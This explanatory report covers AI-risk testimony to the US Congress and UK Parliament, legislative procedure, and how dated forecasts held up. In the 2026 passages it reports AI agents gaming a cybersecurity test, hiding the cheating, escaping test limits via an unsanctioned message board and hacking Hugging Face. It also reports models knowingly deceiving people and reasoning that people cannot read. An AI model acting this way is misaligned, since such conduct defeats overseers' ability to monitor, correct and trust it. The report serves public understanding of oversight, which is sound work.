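# Legislatures and AI risk testimony: warnings heard, laws passed and the pace of AI development

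## How does a warning reach a legislature, and what can the legislature do with it?

Since May 2023, heads of AI companies, academic researchers and people who have quit those companies have told lawmakers, most of them as witnesses, that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Testimony is the written or spoken evidence a witness gives to a legislative committee, and a hearing is the meeting where the committee listens and asks questions. By early December 2026 the US Congress had held many such hearings but had passed no general law on the most capable AI systems, while some American states and some foreign legislatures had acted. Procedures that long predate AI determine much of what happens between a hearing and a law.

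### What the witnesses warn about

The warnings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by its ability to serve many purposes instead of one specific task. The models that count as frontier keep changing as developers release better ones. Lawyers need a steadier test, so statutes usually define frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

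Some of the harms come from misuse, in which a person turns a capable model to a harmful end such as breaking into a network or making a biological weapon. *Guardrails for growth* cites Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on the interest that rogue actors take in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. (Interest is weaker evidence than an attack, but a security service would rather not wait for the stronger kind.)

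Loss of control, in which an AI system does things that its operators did not intend and may not be able to stop, can happen without a hostile person. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the House of Commons in September that this had already happened on a small scale. Over the summer, AI agents, which are models that use digital tools to carry out tasks by themselves, had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had all reported cases. In each case, people had set the task and left the agent to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. Narayan also said that, in the Institute's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

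"Catastrophic risk" covers mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control over AI, all much larger harms than a breach of this kind. Each law sets its own threshold.

### How the warning arrives

The open hearing is the best-known way for a warning to reach a legislature. In the US, witnesses make short oral remarks, submit a longer written version and then take questions from each member in turn, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Hearings collect information. They also draw attention from other members and the press, which is often why they are held.

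Members and their staff also learn a good deal in closed briefings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran a series of "AI Insight Forums". In September 2023, one of them brought company leaders and some of their fiercest critics together in a closed Senate meeting, according to Just Security's *House Meeting on White House AI Overreach Highlights Congressional Inaction*. People may speak more freely in private, but there is no public transcript to check against later events.

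Written evidence matters more in Britain, where any member of the public may submit it. Under the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), a witness can ask a committee to keep a submission anonymous, or to read it without publishing it, though the committee decides. These options could be very important to someone still working at an AI company.

Legislators can respond to a warning more quickly by writing a letter. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister, Narayan, about an incident in July. Several OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to get past their test limits and had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Onwurah asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient,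 requested an answer within two weeks and said both letters would become public. Legislators also write to their own leaders, as Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, did that month to press for a vote on their bill to assess and monitor AI systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

A committee inquiry combines several of these routes. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry, announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), began on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained why they had left. The committee put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials. *Guardrails for growth* came out only five weeks later,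 whereas the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) took fourteen months and drew on over 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions.

### The route of a bill through Congress

Congress must pass a bill to change federal law, and only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce one. The Speaker of the House refers a new bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, while the Senate normally refers it to a single committee. AI touches commerce, national security, science and the courts, so a broad House bill on AI can easily go to several committees at once, each working only on the part under its jurisdiction.

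Most bills get no further than committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair chooses which ones get any attention. For those bills, the decisive step is the markup, a session at which members offer amendments, vote on them and then vote on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. A hearing does not advance a bill in this way. As the Congressional Research Service notes, a bill can advance without a hearing, and a committee can hold ten hearings on a subject without ever scheduling a markup.

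A reported bill goes onto a calendar, but that doesn't guarantee it a vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide what reaches the floor. The House considers most of those bills under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars amendments and requires a two-thirds majority to pass. For the rest, the Rules Committee, on which the majority holds nine seats to four, sets the terms of debate, and a simple majority is enough to pass the bill. The House can therefore move quickly when its leaders want to, but it does little when they don't. In September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the chamber would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess, and individual members had few ways to force a vote.

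Senate rules, by contrast, don't let a simple majority end debate on most questions. Senators can therefore block a bill by prolonging debate indefinitely, or by threatening to, which is called a filibuster. One way around it is unanimous consent, under which a bill goes forward if no senator objects. A single objection defeated an AI safety bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner around the end of September (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of his less contentious bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate at about the same time.

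The other way is cloture, a vote to limit debate:

1. At least 16 senators sign a motion.
2. Two session days later the Senate votes on it. Three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, must agree.
3. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow.
4. The Senate takes its final vote, which needs only a simple majority.

Senators may have to vote to end debate once to bring a bill up and again to finish it. So most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes in practice, even though passage formally requires only a simple majority.

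In September 2026, the Senate blocked a bill that would have required utility regulators to consider charging large power users, such as data centers, for the grid upgrades they make necessary. The House had passed it by 417 to 3. The Senate voted 57 to 43 to advance it, three votes short of the 60 needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). Democrats called the bill toothless, and they did not want to give its Republican sponsor a victory weeks before an election.

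The November midterms gave Democrats 56 Senate seats from January, their largest majority since 2009 but still four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Fifty-six votes are enough to confirm nominees, pass budget measures and override the Senate's own rules, including the 60-vote threshold (Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). Democrats disagree about whether to override the threshold.

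Both chambers must then agree on identical text, by sending amendments back and forth or through a conference committee that negotiates a compromise. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so sponsors usually have to satisfy the White House well before the bill reaches the president.

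All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. An unfinished bill lapses when that Congress ends, however far it has come, and its sponsor must reintroduce it and start again from referral. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and every AI bill still pending then will lapse.

Political scientists use the term "veto point" for any stage at which one person or body can stop a bill. Supporters of a bill in the United States have to get past the committee chair, the committee's majority, the House leadership, a potential bloc of 41 senators, the other chamber and the president. A senator can try to get around some of these veto points by attaching an AI provision to a larger bill that Congress is going to pass anyway, because Senate amendments generally need not concern the same subject as the bill they amend.

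### Where the government controls the timetable

British ministers sit in Parliament, normally command a majority in the House of Commons and control most of its debating time, so a government that wanted a law on frontier models would face far fewer veto points than an American president does. A member's proposal has little prospect of becoming law without the government's support. In September 2026 more than 70 members of the two houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

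In Britain, a witness therefore has to persuade the cabinet. In the United States, no single person can deliver a law, and a witness who convinces the president, the majority leader or a whole committee still leaves others who can block the bill.

### What a committee can do without passing a law

Congress gives its committees wide powers of oversight and investigation, most of which they can use without a new law. A committee can subpoena documents or witnesses, and someone who refuses to comply risks prosecution for contempt. It can also question agency officials in public and publish a report on what it finds. Senators can press a president's nominee for commitments at a confirmation hearing. Spending requires a law, but Congress has to pass spending bills every year, and the committees that write them can increase or cut funding for the office that tests AI models.

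British select committees, which examine the work of government, rely more on publicity. They can call witnesses, and anyone who deliberately misleads them may be in contempt of the House. They also publish recommendations but, according to House of Commons guidance, a committee "can't require anyone to act".

Questioning a minister may yield very little. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to the minister, Narayan, on 16 September 2026 about the government's approach to regulating AI. Narayan (2026) replied within a week, enclosing a newspaper article he had written. He promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" but did not commit the government to any action.

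### The duty to answer

No rule requires Congress to respond to testimony. Even if a witness warns that a technology could kill very large numbers of people, the committee need not publish findings, schedule a markup or explain why it did neither. By the spring of 2024, Congress had held many hearings and forums on AI and its members had proposed dozens of bills, but none had become law. Just Security observed that Republicans and Democrats at one House hearing agreed on this while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

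A British convention partly fills this gap by calling on the government to respond formally to a select committee's report within two months. (Canadian committees may also request a response, and the Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Preparing Government Responses to Parliamentary Committee Reports* tell ministers to get Cabinet approval in time for the parliamentary deadline.) But nobody can enforce the British convention. In June 2026 the chair of the Women and Equalities Committee complained that the health department was two months late in answering a report on cosmetic procedures. The Deputy Speaker replied, "I have no power to compel the Department to produce a response" (Hansard, *Point of Order*, 2026). The Environmental Audit Committee's *Letter to the Secretary of State for Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2026) complained that the housing department had missed the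 deadline for every report in the previous Parliament, by an average of 5.8 months.

Replies to reports on AI have also been late. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill in a report published on 14 September 2026, so a reply was due by 14 November. None had come when campaigners wrote to the prime minister in the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the Open Rights Group posted on 1 December.

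The government did reply to an earlier report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), which appeared on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for a general election. The reply, which the committee published under the same title in 2025, took more than seven months, partly because of the election. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models.

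A year later a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the government had stalled and the promised regulation had still not appeared, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. In November 2026, 22 months after the reply, the business committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The reply did put ministers on record, with a date, as agreeing that a law was necessary, and critics have since been able to quote it back at them. Testimony to Congress produces no such document. Under the convention, the government's answer to *Guardrails for growth* is due around 18 January 2027.

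## What have lawmakers been told about frontier AI since 2023?

The testimony Congress publishes shows that witnesses' requests about AI changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, heads of AI companies asked for rules, and senators debated which kind. By 2025, some of the same companies wanted Congress not to interfere. In 2026, members of Congress were sometimes more frightened than the witnesses.

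### May 2023: a company head asks for a license

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the first in a series of hearings that its chair, Richard Blumenthal, said would help write the rules for AI. Blumenthal began by playing a recording in which a program trained on his floor speeches imitated his voice, reading words written by ChatGPT. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI.

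Altman's warning was grave but short on detail. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that he still hadn't said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He was most specific when he listed what regulators should test for, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, or help create new biological agents.

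Marcus described nearer-term harms. He expected people to use the new systems to mass-produce persuasive lies, sway elections and manipulate markets. He also worried about bad medical advice and about programs that let a model browse the internet and write code by itself. Late in the hearing, he said the panel had hardly talked about long-term risk.

The clearest requests came when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. The license was meant for later systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as a human), not the models of that day. He also wanted safety tests that a model must pass before release, audits by independent experts, and lighter rules for small companies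 and open-source projects. He told another senator that a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, but that he preferred one based on what a model could do.

Marcus asked for a safety review, like the one new drugs go through, before a product reaches 100 million people, and for an agency that could recall products afterwards. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate the riskiest uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked her whether the country needed a new agency, she said "I don't think so", and he said he couldn't understand why.

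The senators were pleased and a little suspicious. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading for regulation. He also conceded that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down. Graham and the Vermont Democrat Peter Welch wanted an agency. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" any agency without enough money and scientists. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, expected the industry to capture any agency Congress created, and preferred to let injured people sue. The members agreed that Congress should act but disagreed from the first day about how. Nearly all of them called social media the mistake they didn't want to repeat, particularly Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

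### July 2023: biological weapons and loss of control

The subcommittee heard a much more specific warning on 25 July. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, grouped the risks by how soon they would arrive and spent his few minutes on the medium-term group, the misuse of models that were getting better at science. His company had spent six months studying biological weapons with outside experts. Some steps in making such a weapon need expertise that is not available from a search engine or a textbook, and their difficulty protects everyone else. According to the record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), Amodei said that current models could fill in some of the steps, "incompletely and unreliably", and that there was a substantial risk of models filling in the rest within two to three years. He said that government officials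 briefed by Anthropic had found the results disquieting. Their reaction was a good reason to pay attention, though senators had little means of checking the study during the hearing.

The other two witnesses were computer scientists, and both spoke about loss of control. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that he and many colleagues had sharply shortened their estimates of when machines would match human intelligence. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said such machines could do harm even if nobody intended it, because an AI system with a badly specified goal will pursue it at people's expense. His example was social media, where developers trained algorithms to maximize clicks and the algorithms learned to manipulate users. He said the developers of language models don't even know what goals their systems have.

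Amodei, Bengio and Russell all wanted binding rules. Amodei asked that developers be barred from releasing a model until it passed a battery of tests. Outsiders and national security experts in government would run some of them. He also wanted tighter security for chips and models, and money for the science of measuring AI. Bengio called for licenses, for at least as much spending on safety as on capabilities, and for secure laboratories under multilateral oversight that would work on defenses against rogue AI. He urged governments to stop companies from publishing large pretrained models, which other people can cheaply adapt for harmful uses. Russell asked for a kill switch that operators must use if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself, and for recalls of systems that break the rules.

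By then Blumenthal supported a new agency, one that would also pay for research on countermeasures. He read out a list of rules he thought both parties could agree on, including licensing, outside audits and disclosure. Days earlier, seven companies had made voluntary promises to the White House, which he welcomed but called unspecific and unenforceable. But his first question to the witnesses was about the 2024 election because, he said, nothing focuses the attention of Congress better. The witnesses talked about deepfakes and targeted disinformation. Hawley began by asking how much of Anthropic Google owned. These were fair questions, but within minutes the hearing had moved from a warning about biological weapons to political advertising and corporate ownership, subjects that senators already knew.

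Hawley doubted that the Senate would act because he had seen plenty of talk about large technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" toward a vote. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, warned that without quick action Congress could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction".

On 12 September, the same subcommittee heard from Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). In November, at a Senate Homeland Security hearing on the philosophy of AI, experts urged Congress to regulate AI and avoid repeating its past failures with transformative technologies (Adkins, 2023, *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*).

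### Nine meetings without a transcript

Chuck Schumer did much of his own work on AI in his AI Insight Forums, nine closed sessions that began the day after Smith testified. After a general opening session, they covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, "safeguarding against AI risks", and national security. Catastrophic risk therefore got two sessions at most.

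The senators who ran the forums defended the format in the resulting report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They invited all their colleagues, acted as moderators and wanted experts to challenge one another candidly, which seldom happens in a hearing, where each witness mainly answers members. They meant the forums to supplement public hearings, not replace them.

In June 2023, before the first meeting, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, wrote to Schumer together with Encode Justice, a youth organization. They supported his search for a bipartisan law but told him that "the work of the Congress should be conducted in the open". They asked him to publish the briefing materials, open later meetings to the public and hear from people harmed by badly designed AI systems. Schumer kept the meetings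 closed, and the Senate never released a full record. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write that technology executives got extraordinary access while neither the press nor the public could test their claims. They also partly blame the secrecy for the failure of the bills that followed, arguing that voters never learned why Congress needed to act.

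The first complaint is stronger than the second. Blumenthal and Hawley held open hearings in the same months, with transcripts and plenty of press coverage, and their proposals stalled too. But the forums did leave a poorer record, because what anyone told senators there survives only in participants' accounts and in notes that reporters pieced together.

### September 2024: the former insiders

The licensing question remained open in 2024, and senators also discussed an independent AI agency at a July hearing on privacy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The witnesses who drew attention that year were people who had left the companies. On 17 September Blumenthal's subcommittee held its sixth AI hearing of that Congress. Its witnesses were Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher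 known for developing "model cards", which document what a model can and cannot do; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Meta.

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner wrote that people in Washington treated AGI as science fiction or marketing, while many scientists at the companies considered it a serious goal that they might reach within 10 or 20 years, and some thought much sooner. Many of these scientists also believed that it could be extremely dangerous. Companies often argued that the science of AI safety was too young for regulation. Toner replied that this was a reason for rules, because the companies were building and selling the systems anyway. She had also seen from the board "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

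Saunders gave the most concrete evidence of the day. He testified that for long periods, he or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's security controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, set up to work out how to control systems smarter than people, no longer existed because its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources. In Saunders (2024), *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, he also forecast that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. His observations deserve more weight than this forecast because he knew OpenAI's security from working there, while nobody could yet know when AGI would arrive.

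He asked for a clear place where employees could report concerns, legal protection for those who did, and outside testing both before and after release. An open letter he attached explains why ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough. That law mostly protects people who report illegal activity, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal because Congress had not regulated them. Confidentiality agreements also stopped employees from raising their concerns with anyone but the company itself.

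Toner's list overlapped with his. She wanted developers to disclose how they trained and tested high-stakes systems, government money for research on measuring AI, an independent auditing profession, whistleblower protection, more technical staff in government and clear rules on liability. She described these measures as "light-touch", and they were much milder than the licenses that Bengio and Altman had requested the year before. She reasoned that since nobody knows how fast AI will progress, a government should first make sure it will notice the progress. She also disputed the argument that regulation would give China the lead, writing that China was already regulating AI, faced serious economic problems and was far from overtaking the United States.

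Harris called for national rules and said that companies asked for regulation in public while their lobbyists tried to kill or weaken every bill, according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*.

The two senior senators, Blumenthal and Hawley, needed little persuading. Blumenthal recalled Altman assuring him in his office of safeguards and "all kinds of guardrails". He now urged colleagues not to trust the large technology companies (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). He and Hawley had drafted a framework with licenses, an independent oversight body and liability for harm. Hawley observed that executives who had promised wonderful things in earlier testimony always seemed to have money at stake.

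### 2025: the race with China

Republicans won control of the Senate in the next election, and on 8 May 2025 Altman testified before Congress for the first time in two years. The hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", was held by the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-center company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft testified with him. The danger they described was that the United States might lose its lead in AI.

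Altman told Cruz that the lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". He asked for more chips, data, energy and supercomputers, and for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". The senators were largely friendly, and Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (2025) noted that Altman hardly referred to safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), Altman also said that requiring companies to get approval before release would be "disastrous" and that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules. In effect, he wanted light national rules instead of state rules.

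Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summed up the four executives' request as a "hands-off approach". The House select committee on China held a hearing on AI in June. By mid-year, a writer for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, judged that competition with China had become the dominant concern in Congress. The writer, who had testified at three AI hearings, welcomed the change.

### 2026: the fear returns

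By the spring of 2026, some members of Congress were openly worried about AI. On 16 April, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with executives, academics and policy specialists, titled "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Anthropic had just said that it would limit its Mythos model to selected customers because the model could get past conventional cybersecurity. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story posted by the office of Rep. Dave Min.

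The witnesses' answers were calmer than the question they were asked. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the federal government to fund safety research seriously. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its edge if Congress ignored national security problems. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible rules in place before it was too late. Witnesses had tried to alarm members three years earlier, but at this hearing a member of each party expressed alarm himself.

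After the Hugging Face breach that summer, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, arranged a private, bipartisan one-hour briefing for senators on 16 September. The scheduled speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the breach. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the program, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). The 2023 forums were also closed to the public, but they included AI companies.

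The open hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", took place two weeks later, on 30 September. Hawley, by then in the majority, chaired it in a subcommittee that also oversees disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) reported on the five witnesses who came.

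Chris Painter runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. He testified that about 700 of the 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched in a cybersecurity test took part in the breach, which grew out of a larger effort to cheat on the test and hide the cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research looks for deception in AI models, said that researchers already saw models knowingly mislead people in pursuit of other goals. He asked for independent evaluations throughout development and closer monitoring, and wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable to people. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could no longer interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. The year before, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English that they could not fully follow,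 and nobody had a reliable fix.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, described companies handing the work of building AI to AI systems, with fewer and fewer people supervising. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that criminal law usually depends on what a person intended, but an AI agent acting by itself can cause harm that no person intended. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, when an AI agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure.

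Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, told lawmakers that in his experience AI was mainly making old attacks on industrial equipment faster and easier, rather than inventing new ones. He gave an example from Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI system pointed an attacker to a water utility's control network and tried thousands of passwords. None worked, because the utility had changed the default ones. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks, and he wanted better sharing of information about threats and one clear federal contact during an attack.

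The senators split over China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried that the US would be at a competitive disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Gallego doubted that a government that censors the internet would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that Congress didn't know how many such incidents companies had kept quiet. Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their systems caused, much as he had proposed to Altman in May 2023.

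### How the companies' requests changed

Altman had taken a third position in Washington that June. People familiar with his message said he was urging Congress to reject any rule requiring developers to get federal approval before a release. He wanted more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department instead, and more government scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) described this as a request for the capacity to evaluate models without the authority to block them. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test their models for up to 30 days before full release.

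Altman had also asked for testing in 2023, but he had since dropped his proposal that the government be able to refuse or revoke licenses. The timing is awkward for OpenAI because he said in 2023 that licensing was meant for later, more powerful systems, and by 2026, when those systems were much closer, he opposed it.

The R Street Institute links the companies' new tone to the change of president, since Trump immediately repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI and his administration campaigned against "excessive regulation". Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had changed. Goldman reported that half of the staff who worked on long-term risks had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales by May 2025.

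Harris's complaint about lobbyists suggests a less flattering reading, in which companies always favor regulation in general but oppose each actual bill. He made it in September 2024, before Trump's return, so if he was right, the change of president can't be the full explanation. The argument about China wasn't new either. When Welch asked in May 2023 what might go wrong with an AI agency, Altman first answered that it could slow American industry and let China move ahead. This doesn't prove that the early warnings were insincere. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, said at the time that Altman's sincerity was obvious to anyone sitting next to him.

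Other AI companies' positions differed from Altman's. IBM opposed a new agency from the start. Amodei did not ask for one in his opening statement to the subcommittee, but Anthropic's proposal to require models to pass tests before release was close to the approvals that Altman later opposed.

### Who was seldom heard

Executives, professors and former employees gave most of the testimony. Hickok and Rotenberg had asked Schumer to include people whom AI systems had already harmed, but none of the main hearings on frontier models had such a person on its panel. Workers appear in the record mostly through documents. The record for May 2023 includes a letter from Ed Stackhouse, a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, and in July Hawley submitted a *Wall Street Journal* article about the toll on workers who cleaned up ChatGPT.

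Current employees below senior management were also missing from the witnesses. Saunders and Toner could speak because they had left OpenAI, and the letter attached to Saunders's testimony describes what might happen to employees who spoke out while still there. The absence of current staff weakens the evidence, because former employees' knowledge quickly goes out of date and chief executives have products to sell.

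Government specialists struggled to get noticed. While Altman testified in May 2023, the Senate Homeland Security Committee was holding its own AI hearing in the same building. Its witnesses included the government data scientist Taka Ariga, the law professor Daniel Ho and the AI researcher Lynne Parker. A summary on Stanford Law School's website calls that hearing "arguably more important", but few people remember it.

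Senators also rarely saw a company answer its critics face to face. Altman and Marcus testified side by side in 2023, and Marcus got an answer from Altman that Blumenthal had not. The May 2025 panel consisted of four executives. In September 2026 no AI developer appeared at either the briefing or the hearing. With Altman's chair empty, the senators could not put their witnesses' charges to the companies, as the British business committee did that October.

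## How well have the dated predictions in testimony held up?

Much of the testimony to Congress about frontier AI was forecasting. Anyone can check a forecast that states what will happen and by when. A probability helps too, because "could" and "plausible" fit almost any outcome. Most testimony since 2023 includes none of these, but a few witnesses gave dates. By December 2026, two of the dates had passed: Dario Amodei's window for biological weapons and the 2024 election, which worried Sam Altman. Most of the others fall between September 2027 and the end of 2028.

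### Biological weapons within two to three years

Amodei's best-known warning, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), was conditional. He saw a "substantial risk" that the AI systems of 2025 or 2026 would fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Fox News quoted a spoken version of the sentence that lacked this condition.

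Because of that condition, the absence of an attack by July 2026 proves very little. Companies did add safeguards, and Anthropic had already trained its models to be less forthcoming on the subject. A fair test would turn the safeguards off and measure how much the models could help someone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this from June to August 2025, as Amodei's window opened, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

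The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the three companies' best models. Over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Nobody told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

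The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

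So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested only novices, while Amodei had warned about a wider range of people with the technical ability to mount an attack. A biology graduate with a good model may be more worrying than a novice. The models were from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only two weeks before the end. The trial did not test models released in the last eleven months of Amodei's window.

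Other evidence from the same period looked more alarming. Saunders testified in September 2024 that OpenAI's new o1 model was the first to show steps toward a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Hong and colleagues note that leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge. But planning is easier than laboratory work, and in the DNA task the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and reagents.

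Amodei's forecast therefore looks premature for novices and is unsettled for people with training. Experts also wrongly expected a large effect. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, and both figures were too high. These errors are a reason to be wary of expert predictions in this field, including reassuring ones.

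### Persuasion and the 2024 election

Altman's most concrete worry in May 2023 was persuasion. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told Josh Hawley he was nervous about models' ability to manipulate people through one-on-one "interactive disinformation", particularly with "an election next year". Gary Marcus had gone further in his opening statement, predicting that chatbots would "clandestinely shape our opinions" and that outsiders would use AI to affect elections.

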